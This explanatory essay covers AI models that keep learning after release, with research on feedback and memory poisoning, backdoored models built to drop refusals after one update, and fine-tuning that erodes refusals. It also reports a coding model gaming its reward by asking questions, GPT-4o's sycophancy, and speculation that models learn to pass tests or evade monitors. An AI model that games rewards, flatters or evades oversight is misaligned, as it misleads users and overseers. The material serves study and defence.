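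A second fault was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking the user a question instead of editing. Some questions are useful, because requests can be ambiguous. With a reward like Tab's, the model would still have a reason to act whenever it was likely to succeed, so the number of questions would level off. Jackson and colleagues write that, because of a quirk in Composer's reward, the incentive to ask instead of edit never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, but did not publish what the quirk was.

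Both faults arose without an attacker. The updates fitted their local data well, as they did in the linear example with the temporary quirk, but the data contained no penalty for the behaviour that went wrong. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because it would have lacked the same penalty. In both cases the remedy was to change the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a built-in safeguard. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users who want to get things done complain, so each exploit works like a bug report. That seems right for broken tool calls, which leave a programmer with nothing. But the safeguard works only if users dislike the result and someone notices that they do. The discarded examples show how the second condition can fail, since Cursor's own data pipeline was throwing the evidence away.

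The feedback will also get slower as coding agents take on longer jobs. Most users currently react within an hour of an edit, but an agent that works alone for several hours gets feedback only on the whole job. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be more informative but less frequent. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in the same interview as Dzhulgakov that Cursor would eventually have to lengthen its cycle for this reason. He added that longer jobs make it harder to work out which of the model's many steps led to the feedback.

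### When users reward the wrong answer

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The reward used in training reflected users' reactions, some of which favoured this behaviour.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains such updates. The model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had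 been limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation shows how harmless-looking changes can add up in this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.3 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 0.35 points lower on each of two new signals. The weights of all the signals add up to one.

| Weight of main signal | Weight of each new signal | Advantage of the honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 0.30 |
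| 75% | 25%, with only one of them in use | 0.14 |
| 50% | 25%, with both in use | −0.03 |

If only one of the new signals is added, the honest answer still scores higher, so testing each change separately would reveal no problem. Adding both makes training start to favour flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of the real changes. It said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift and that in some cases a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse.

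The tests before release had the same weakness as the training signal. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, and their ratings, among other measures, suggested that they liked it. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them. Validation would have failed in the same way on Pawlak and colleagues' poisoned tasks, because the validation images were blurred too. A few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

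OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a mistake in one shared update could reach many of them in four or five days.

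In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users rate an answer right away, but the consequences of bad advice may take weeks to appear. Cursor has an advantage because its reward can include whether code is still in place later, and users tend to delete code that doesn't work. When someone asks a chatbot whether to quit a job, there is no comparable evidence about the answer within five hours.

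OpenAI updated GPT-4o through separate releases rather than continuous learning. It had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, with human review before each one. The failure still happened, so a slower cycle does not by itself protect a model from skewed feedback, though it does give developers more time to examine a candidate before release.

### Hostile feedback

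Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of users corrupting a model. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and took it down within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, attributed this to a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not say what the vulnerability was. Some of the messages repeated text that users had told Tay to repeat, which requires no learning, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from changes to the model.

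Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether ratings alone can change a shared model's responses. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and rate the responses, but cannot see the training system or write the responses used for training. Many developers had considered this kind of feedback fairly safe because users can only reward responses the model has already generated.

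The attacker gets around this by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then rewarding the false one whenever it appears. The randomness matters. If the model produces the false statement with probability p, the attacker has a chance to reward it in a fraction p of attempts. Each reward can raise its probability by an amount roughly proportional to 1 − p, because little is left to learn once the model nearly always says it. The expected effect of an attempt is then proportional to

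p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 at p = ½ but only about 0.01 at p = 1%. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of attempts, Qwen 2.5 in 47% and Zephyr in 68%, all close enough to a half for the method to work.

The researchers then simulated the training step on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They mixed poisoned ratings into a public dataset of ordinary feedback and trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from single ratings. Its loss for one rated response is

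1 − σ(fβ(r − z₀))

where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The quantity r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become since training began, z₀ measures how far the model has moved overall, and β sets how quickly the effect levels off. Because the loss flattens as r grows, a single rating can't push a response's probability up forever. The rule also compares the model with its original version, which makes it a kind of anchor.

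The anchor did not prevent the attack. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model chose the false option in these shares of tests:

| Attacker's goal | Question with two options | Open-ended question |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 65% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 81% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the animal 5% of the time and agreed with the false financial news in 34% of tests. The second rate was higher because small models often guess at such questions. The attack hardly changed the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, so an operator who watched only that score would have seen nothing unusual.

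A model guessing between two options will pick the false one half the time, so a rise from 5% to about 50% can mean that training made the model unsure without teaching it the falsehood. A simpler version of the attack on the invented animal, which left out the question the attacker cared about, reached only 51%. The figures for the stronger version and for financial news are clearly above chance. The open-ended result for code is the most worrying, because people use coding models for open-ended requests. The vulnerable code switched off a check that a web connection is genuine. Models are trained on plenty of code that does this, so the attacker only had to increase how often the model wrote code it already wrote sometimes.

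Getting the model to state an invented fact in its open-ended answers was much harder. For the animal and the financial news, those answers stayed the same with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time, but few attackers could supply half of all the feedback.

For a large service, the most important result is that poisoned examples can work even when heavily diluted. In the financial news test with two options, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, a share of about 1%, raised agreement from 34% to 73%. In the intrusion detector of Kloft and Laskov, a 1% share would move the average by at most 0.01 radii, because every honest point pulls it back. But ordinary ratings about recipes or homework don't correct a false belief about the stock market, just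 as the honest mail in the spam filter example never corrected the weight of the invented word.

Hillel and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the training data. They point to a similar finding by Souly and colleagues (2025) for other kinds of training data. If this holds for bigger models, adding honest users would not protect a service much unless some of them ask about the subject of the attack and rate the false answers down. Popular subjects would then be safer than obscure ones. The experiment could not show users correcting the model this way, because its ordinary feedback came from a fixed general dataset and the researchers trained the model only once on each mixture.

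The training method may matter more than the paper suggests. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses, the effect was about 11% on questions with two options and 5% on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to KTO, but they are far below 51% or 65%. The tests also used small open models. Commercial services may filter their feedback, limit how much one account can contribute, or combine ratings with other rewards, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Any of these measures could weaken the attack.

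### One shared model or many personal ones

One person's feedback is a small part of what a shared model learns from, but it affects everyone who uses the model. In a personal model, that feedback makes up much more of the data and affects only one person. If one of 1,000 equal contributors to a shared model is hostile, the attacker supplies 0.1% of the data. Someone whose personal model learns from their own writing and from documents other people send them may be much more exposed. If those documents make up a fifth of the data, an attacker who controlled all of them would supply 20%.

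Kloft and Laskov's detector shows what this difference means for a learner that takes averages:

| | Shared model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's share | 0.1% | 20% |
| Limit on displacement, in radii | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| People affected | 1,000 | 1 |
| What the attacker needs for the nearest exploit (5.5%) | 55 of 1,000 contributors | 28% of outside documents |
| What the attacker needs for the farthest exploit (15.2%) | 152 of 1,000 contributors | 76% of outside documents |

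If harm were proportional to displacement, the attack on the shared model would do four times as much total harm, since 0.001 × 1,000 people = 1, compared with 0.25 for the personal model. But many real harms are all-or-nothing. An exploit either gets through or doesn't, and all twenty in Kloft and Laskov's tests needed a displacement of more than 0.001 radii but less than 0.25. An attacker will therefore usually prefer a personal model for fooling one particular person, but has more to gain from a shared model when trying to spread a false belief as widely as possible, especially if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

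Teams and companies lie between these extremes. Cursor was exploring versions of Composer specialised for single organisations. In a company with 50 equally active programmers, each would supply 2% of the feedback, 20 times the share of each user in an equally active group of 1,000.

The company Engram takes the idea further. Engram (2026) announced in June that it had raised $98 million to train models that learn what a particular organisation knows, with Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI company Harvey as early partners. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram co-founder Jessy Lin describes a separate model for each team, trained on the team's documents, its conversations with AI agents and its feedback. Engram describes its models as "always training". Its founders eventually want everyone to have a personal model, and Dan Biderman, the chief executive, speaks of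 hundreds of millions of them. These plans are at an early stage, and the work with Microsoft 365 was still a pilot in August 2026, according to AI Engineer's profile *Engram*.

Biderman wants to filter the training data as little as possible. He compares the models to people, who see a lot of garbage on TikTok and still don't "completely go off the rails". The comparison fits worthless data better than data that someone wrote to mislead a particular reader. The effects of worthless videos partly cancel, like independent errors in a batch of gradients, but documents that all repeat the same false claim push the model toward that claim. In a law firm, some of the documents in a case come from the opposing side, which has good reason to influence the firm's model.

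The way Engram trains its models does make it easier to contain damage. It often uses adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to an existing model. In one common type, called LoRA, a large weight matrix W stays frozen and the model uses

W + BA

instead, where B and A are two thin matrices that training can change. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has a width of 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The provider can keep a separate adapter for every customer, so poisoned data from one team need not affect another, and deleting an adapter restores the original model exactly.

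An adapter limits who is affected, but not how far training can change the model for that team. B and A can contain large numbers, and a small change in the right place can alter one specific answer. Deleting the adapter also discards everything useful the team has taught it, the same drawback resets had in test-time adaptation.

### False entries in written memories

An attacker can also target the written notes that many AI agents keep. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, contrasts this with ordinary prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or an email mislead an assistant. The effect normally ends with the conversation. Memory poisoning puts a false fact or instruction into the assistant's permanent memory. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia told O'Flaherty that an assistant may act on it weeks later, in a conversation unrelated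 to the attacker.

The attack has three stages. First, the agent reads a text containing the false claim and saves the claim as a note, perhaps as part of a summary. For example, an email might say that a supplier has changed its bank account. Next, the user makes a related request, such as paying the supplier's invoice, and the system searches its memory for relevant notes and adds them to the model's input. The model then acts on the false note as if the user had written it. By then, nothing in the conversation looks suspicious, and the original email may no longer be available.

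A single false note can strongly influence a model's answer even when the memory is large, because the model reads only the notes retrieved for each request. One false note among 1,000 is 0.1% of the memory. If the system retrieves the five most relevant notes and the false one is among them, it makes up 20% of the notes the model reads, and it may be the only one on the subject. It has no effect on requests that don't retrieve it, so a test with general questions would be unlikely to find it.

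Experiments confirm that corrupting a tiny share of the stored data can be enough. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, attacked three agents that looked up stored examples, one for driving, one for answering questions and one for health records. They corrupted less than 0.1% of the stored data and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average when a request contained a trigger they had chosen. Performance on normal requests fell by less than 1%. Their attacker could write to the memory directly, but Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, showed that a user could plant harmful entries just by talking to an agent that kept one memory for all its users. As with trained models, the damage spreads further when users share a memory. If every user has a separate memory, the attacker has to get the false claim in front of each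 victim's agent.

A false note is much easier to inspect and remove than a change in weights. A user can open a file such as CLAUDE.md, read it and delete one line without losing the rest. If poisoned feedback has changed a model's weights, the operator usually has to restore an earlier checkpoint, which also discards the good updates made since then.

Readable notes only help if somebody reads them and can recognise a false one, which is hard when a wrong bank account number looks just like the right one. Recording where each entry came from would help, since a payment detail from an unknown sender deserves more suspicion than one the user typed. Deleting a false entry doesn't reverse payments the agent has already made, and the agent may have copied the claim into other notes.

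Developers are now combining the two kinds of memory. According to the AI Engineer profile, Engram's research with Harvey uses trained weights, structured notes and document search together. Biderman sees a place for each, and notes that constantly changing facts are hard to store in weights. In a combined system, a false claim can also move from one store to the other. If an agent answers questions using a poisoned note and the company later trains the model on those conversations, the model may learn the claim, and deleting the note would then not remove it from the weights.

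## What a test says about a model after its next update

Cursor tests each new version of Composer before releasing it. Each test measures the answers one set of weights produces. The next update changes those weights, including the ones that make the model refuse harmful requests. To rely on the old test, a developer would have to know how the update will change the model, and the model's current answers may not show that.

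### Two networks that pass the same tests

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that two models can give the same answer to every query and still behave differently after the same update. We can see how in a very small network. Suppose x1 measures how much a message resembles an ordinary question, and x2 measures how much it resembles a forbidden request. The output measures how fully the model answers, with 0 meaning a refusal.

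| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | x1 | x1 + 100·x2 |
| Second hidden unit | x2 | 100·x2 |
| Output | first unit | first unit − second unit |
| Output for any message | x1 | x1 |

In network B, the forbidden request (0, 1) sets both hidden units to 100, and the output layer subtracts one from the other. Both networks therefore refuse the request, and they respond identically to every query.

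Now both networks learn from one harmless example, the ordinary question (1, 0) with a correct output of 2. They use the squared-error loss from earlier examples and a learning rate of 0.01. Each network's output is too low by 1, so gradient descent raises the output weight of the first hidden unit from 1 to 1.01. It also changes some weights on x1, but these have no effect on the forbidden request. Network A still outputs 0 for that request, while network B outputs

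1.01 × 100 − 100 = 1

Network B now answers the forbidden request as fully as it answered an ordinary question before the update. If its builder had used 500 instead of 100, the output would be 5.

The general recipe replaces the weight matrices W1 and W2 of two neighbouring layers with AW1 and W2A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel in the output but not in the gradients. Given a list of forbidden answers and a set of update data, Bakman and colleagues prove under mild technical conditions that a model that gives none of these answers now may give one after a single gradient step. No test based only on the model's answers can rule this out, even with unlimited queries. In a two-page summary, they add that a layer with h hidden units can hide up to h − 1 forbidden answers, or 4,095 for a layer of 4,096 units.

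The proof assumes that the builder knows the update in advance. In the example, network B would output only 0.1 if the learning rate were ten times smaller, or −1 if the correct output were 0 instead of 2.

The theorem also covers only tests of the current model. A developer can apply the update to a copy and test the copy, which would expose network B immediately. But that test can't establish with certainty how the model will behave after the following update.

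### Language models built to fail after one update

Bakman and colleagues then built language models with this weakness by training them to minimise the sum of two losses:

L(θ; good answers) + L(θ′; bad answers)

Here θ′ are the weights after one gradient step on harmless data. The first term makes the current model behave well, and the second makes it behave badly after the step. The harmless data were 32 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers.

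The researchers tested three kinds of failure: answering harmful requests, answering trivia questions falsely, and revealing facts about invented authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The table gives results in per cent, before and after one update on the harmless data:

| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | "Forgotten" facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
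| Llama 3B, original | 97.5 → 97.3 | 58.8 → 58.2 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama 3B, fragile | 95.4 → 8.5 | 54.9 → 6.2 | 0 → 100 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 85.2 → 80.9 | 63.5 → 67.2 | 12.5 → 15 |
| Mistral 7B, fragile | 94.8 → 4.4 | 61.4 → 12.6 | 0 → 100 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the original, so someone using this test to choose between them would have picked the fragile one.

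Different update data could also trigger the failure. The fragile Llama model answered 9.4% of the harmful requests safely after an update on other Alpaca examples, and 22.3% after an update on a different instruction dataset. An update on school mathematics problems hardly triggered the failure, and the model answered 92.3% safely. Further harmless training did not repair the model, which still answered only 31.7% of the harmful requests safely after 200 updates on other Alpaca examples.

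The method failed at a very small step size. When a Llama model was trained to become unsafe after a step ten times smaller, it answered only 54% of harmful requests safely before any update, so an ordinary test would have caught it.

To measure the effect of scale, the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to hide random sequences of tokens and reveal them after one update. They varied the width of its LoRA adapter from 2 to 16, and the number of sequences the model could hide grew roughly in proportion. This result agrees with the theorem, but because it compares adapters of different sizes on one model, it does not show that larger language models hide more.

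Unlike networks A and B, the fragile and original language models do not give identical answers, so a thorough enough test might tell them apart before the update. Bakman and colleagues reply that a builder can add any known test to the data used to train good behaviour. That works against public tests but not necessarily private ones.

All of this required deliberate training by someone who controlled the weights. The risk in these experiments is therefore to people who download a model from an untrusted supplier and then update it. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such extreme fragility. The original models in their tests changed little after one update.

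### Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals

More than one update can do considerable damage without anyone planning it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two models on harmless Alpaca examples and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. They either changed all the weights or trained only a LoRA adapter. They also tested a version of Llama that they had first trained on about 10,000 additional refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests with unsafe answers, in per cent:

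| Model | Weights trained | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | All | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama 8B | Adapter | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama 8B, extra refusals | All | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| Llama 8B, extra refusals | Adapter | 0 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 7B | All | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen 7B | Adapter | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

The model trained on the 100 examples five times in batches of 20, so 25 updates were enough to undo most of the effect of 10,000 refusals. Filtering the data would not have prevented this. Even when the researchers picked the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the Llama models gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful requests.

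Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. When they measured the signals for refusing and complying layer by layer, the signal for refusing still rose, but the signal for complying rose higher. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing. That figure is weak evidence about where the damage lies, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word. The recovery results are more convincing, because they required so few examples that the model could hardly have learned from scratch what counts as harmful. Training on ten examples of refusals brought unsafe answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

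Findings differ on how common such damage is. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science questions. Safety usually declined during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they had started, and only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, became more harmful on average.

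They also found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and that the automated judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A model that appears less safe may therefore be less coherent instead. This probably does not explain the results of Guo and colleagues, since models trained on Alpaca learn to write full answers. However, their full fine-tuning damaged more than refusals, since it lowered the Llama model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%.

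Part of the disagreement may come from which weights were trained and on what data. Guo and colleagues also found that adapters did much less harm than full fine-tuning, and Alpaca may weaken refusals more than mathematics does because it consists of instructions to follow. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model after adapter training on school mathematics, one of the tasks that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used. A developer therefore has to measure the updated model's safety, because training on harmless data may or may not have reduced it.

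### When safety training is no longer the last step

Developers normally give a model its safety training near the end of training, then test it and release it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how this process fails for CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate reason, so it learns to give in when people push back. It may also learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation looks like a test. The test results from before release would then no longer describe the model people are using.

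In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the researcher Stephanie Chan similarly argues that developers cannot repeat safety testing and alignment training after every update at their present cost. Developers run extensive safety tests on a fixed model, and the reinforcement learning that aligns it with human preferences is a large and expensive stage. Repeating the tests often also creates a new problem, because a model that learns from its interactions may learn to pass them.

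A 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong goes further and considers whether a model's goals could change. Its third part, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways this might happen:

- **Training on the job.** Developers choose the tasks in safety training, but after release a model learns from whatever work it gets. An agent rewarded for sales might become manipulative.
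- **Reflection.** An agent that finds its goals in conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless, might rank one above the other and save that conclusion for later.
- **Spread between copies.** If many copies of a model share a memory or weight updates, a goal that one copy acquires can reach the others.

The post also argues that safety training loses its "last-mover advantage", meaning that later learning can override it. Later learning can also weaken other precautions. Developers can remove dangerous information from the original training data, but a model that keeps learning may acquire it after release. A separate monitor that checks the model's outputs could become less effective if the model learns from the monitor's decisions how to avoid detection.

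The evidence for these claims is uneven. The experiments by Guo and colleagues directly support the claim that the last-mover advantage is lost, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that user feedback can change a model's behaviour in unwanted ways. The argument about reflection rests mostly on analogies with human reasoning. According to the post, the danger is much greater if updates are opaque and can take the model arbitrarily far from the tested version, but companies are somewhat unlikely to release such models to the public.

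The results of Guo and colleagues also suggest a remedy. If a few examples of refusals can repair the damage, a developer could end each update with safety training. The LessWrong post suggests a small amount of daily training in the model's intended character. But Guo and colleagues measured recovery on refusals, and a few examples may not correct subtler changes, such as a habit of flattering users.

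### Retesting each version

The most direct way to address these concerns is to keep updates separate from use. The developer updates a copy of the model and releases it only if it passes its tests, as Cursor does. Users then always interact with a tested model.

Whether it is feasible to test every version depends on how many there are. An update every five hours produces about 1,750 versions a year. Chan imagines 500 large companies, each with a model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day. If each company instead released one tested version a day, there would be only 500 a day, but each model would learn about the morning's events a day late.

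Small tests are less informative. If a model refuses all of 300 independently chosen harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Comparing each version only with the one before can also miss a gradual decline. If each version may refuse 0.1 percentage points less often than the last, 50 updates can lower the refusal rate by 5 points without failing a check. Comparing every version with the same original model prevents this.

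Averages can hide serious failures as well, as *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out. The paper measures how much an update increases the model's loss on examples of safe answers. If the average increase is at most ε and an increase of τ is unacceptable, the share of prompts with an unacceptable increase can be as high as

ε/τ

With ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, up to 10% of prompts could become unacceptably worse while the model still met the limit on the average.

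A developer can keep a model from learning a test by running the test on a frozen copy and excluding the test conversations from training. This does not help if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes that same test, so some tests have to stay unused until the end.

### Watching the changes

The Oxford initiative proposes limiting how far a deployed model may drift from the tested version before someone must test it again. Whether this works depends on how the developer measures drift. In the two small networks, no weight moved by more than 0.01, so a limit on weight changes would not have required a new test of either one, even though network B went from refusing the forbidden request to answering it. A limit on changes to answers would have required a new test of network B, but only if the forbidden request was among those the developer used to compare answers.

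The initiative also proposes checking whether the internal features behind refusals survive each update. This could be faster than testing thousands of prompts. But in the models that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned, the signal for refusing survived while the refusals disappeared, so the check would also have to cover how that signal affects the answer.

Some monitoring does not depend on an old test. Chan suggests classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs during use, and tests of rules that should hold even when the right answer changes. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic laws the same way day and night, even after the laws change. Chan notes that researchers have not yet applied these methods to continual learning and that the methods are probably not sufficient.

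Written memories, such as a CLAUDE.md file, record what an agent has learned, so they could make some learning systems easier to monitor than a frozen model without a memory. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that some of these memories showed an agent had learned to exploit its reward. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) tests an automated method that looks for changes in behaviour from single edits to an agent's skill files, which contain written instructions for particular tasks. So far the method covers only one trait, a tendency to seek out data, and the test used 63 skills from one public collection.

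Learning during use can also help correct a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests using the failures that monitors detect in further training. It adds that continual learning for large agents remains mostly unsolved.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* proposes testing the learning process as well as the model. Before release, testers would let the system learn from many different experiences in a controlled environment and record how its behaviour develops. After release, they would try to forecast how its behaviour will change. This approach would expose a model like network B if the experiences included the right kind of update, but no finite set can cover every possible experience.

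### What the law requires when a model changes

Current rules mostly require action when a developer releases a model or makes a large change to it. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. If the system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. These high-risk duties will not apply before December 2027.

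The EU exception allows a system to keep learning without a new assessment for every update, but the provider has to predict the changes. Tests of the original model are not enough to support that prediction. A stronger plan would also specify which tests each update must pass and what happens if it fails.

Parts of both laws use computing power to decide which models to regulate. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that computing power becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do, because the model may gain abilities through use that its original training did not give it. The experiments by Guo and colleagues show a similar problem for safety, since 25 updates take almost no computing compared with the original training.

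Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend describes a developer that trains a model not to discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent whose everyday use unintentionally makes it discriminate. The agent caused the change but may be the least able to notice or prevent it. Regulators could require continuous monitoring of each user's model, but this would threaten privacy. They could instead regulate how developers allow their models to change.

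Companies can also set stricter rules for themselves. After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if user tests looked good. That commitment applies to separate releases that people review, but a model that updates itself every few minutes would leave them no time to do so.

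## Checking data before an update and undoing it afterwards

An operator can stop a bad update when the data arrive, just before the learner trains on them, or before the new model is released. If all the checks fail, the operator can still try to undo the damage. Every check also blocks or delays some learning from legitimate data.

### Filtering and clipping

A filter discards suspicious data before the model learns from them. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, analyses four filters that protect a linear classifier. The classifier labels an input x as positive if θ·x is above zero. After each example with label y, which is +1 or −1, it learns by

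θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η y x / (1 + exp(y θ(t)·x))

Each example therefore pushes the weights in the direction yx. The attacker knows the filter and the whole stream, and can insert examples anywhere. The attacker wants to move the weights to a target, such as the exact opposite of the correct weights.

The simplest filter discards inputs longer than a limit R. It never stops this attacker, because a short input can point in any direction. To bring the weights within ε of a target of length λ, the attacker needs at most about

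C ln(λ/ε)

examples, where C is roughly proportional to 1/(ηR) when R is small. For a target of length 1, this is 4.6C examples to get within 0.01 and 9.2C to get within 0.0001. Halving R roughly doubles the attacker's work, but it also discards more honest data.

The "slab" filter can stop a reversal completely. It measures each example's position along the line between the average positive and the average negative example, and discards examples too far from their own class's average. Suppose these averages are at x1 = 2 and x1 = −2, and the filter allows a distance of 1.5. Accepted positive examples then have x1 between 0.5 and 3.5, and accepted negative ones between −3.5 and −0.5. Since yx1 is positive for both, no accepted example can lower the weight on x1. If the filter allows a distance of 2.5, the attacker can submit a positive example at x1 = −0.5, which lowers the weight.

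Even the tighter slab doesn't restrict inputs in other directions. The attacker could send the input (0.5, 10) with a positive label and raise the weight on an irrelevant second feature. A third filter blocks this by limiting the distance from the class average in every direction. But honest examples with hundreds of features usually lie far from their average, so the limit has to be generous, which can let the attacker's inputs through again. The fourth defence has a trusted person label the attacker's inputs. This prevents false labels but fails if correctly labelled inputs can still push the weights towards the target.

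The researchers tested the first three filters on tumour data, film reviews, handwritten digits and pictures of bags and sandals. The slab filter did best and could rule out a reversal while keeping 70% to 80% of honest examples. In a second test, the attacker controlled a random 10% of positions in the stream and tried to cause as many errors as possible while the model was learning. Error rates were usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the examples. Tighter filters slowed learning, and looser ones let in too much poisoned data.

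Filters also worked better on easy problems. In one of the paper's examples, each honest input contains one of 10,000 features, and every eleventh example is hostile. Ten honest examples raise the sum of the weights by at most about 5, while one hostile example that covers 1,000 features can lower it by about 16. The length filter accepts the hostile example because it is not longer than an honest one. With more than 99% probability, the classifier misjudges at least half of the first million honest examples. With only one feature, the attacker can cause no more errors than there are hostile examples.

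These guarantees hold against attackers who know the filter, but only for linear classifiers and a filter built from clean data. Recent results for neural networks are less encouraging. In 2026 Nguyen and Nguyen got past filters that skip uncertain images, and Guo and colleagues found that training a language model on harmless examples weakened its refusals, even when the examples were those that conflicted least with safety.

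Clipping keeps a suspicious point but reduces it to a fixed limit, as when the network monitor counts a 1,000-kilobyte request as 20 kilobytes. An attacker who knows the limit can send requests of exactly 20 kilobytes, which works equally well against clipping and filtering. But if all legitimate requests grew to 30 kilobytes, the monitor's estimate would rise to 20 if it clipped them and stay at 10 if it discarded them.

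An operator can also clip gradients to a maximum length G. With a learning rate of η, k hostile updates can then move the weights by at most ηkG. For example, if η = 0.01 and G = 1, 100 hostile updates can move them by at most 1. Clipping only slows the attack, unless updates from honest data move the weights back.

### Testing the effect of each message

An operator can measure how a data point changes the model instead of judging whether it looks unusual. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried this on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Their attacker sends messages that contain a whole dictionary. The filter correctly learns these messages as spam, but then also treats ordinary words as signs of spam. With 1% of the training messages, the attacker made the filter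 misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The messages were very long, so the attacker's share of the words was far larger than 1%.

The defence, called Reject On Negative Impact, trained a small filter on 20 older messages, then again with the new message added. It compared the two filters on 50 other messages, repeated this with five different samples, and rejected the new message if it made the filter too much less accurate on average. Each dictionary message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam added at most 4.4 errors. A threshold between these values caught every dictionary message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

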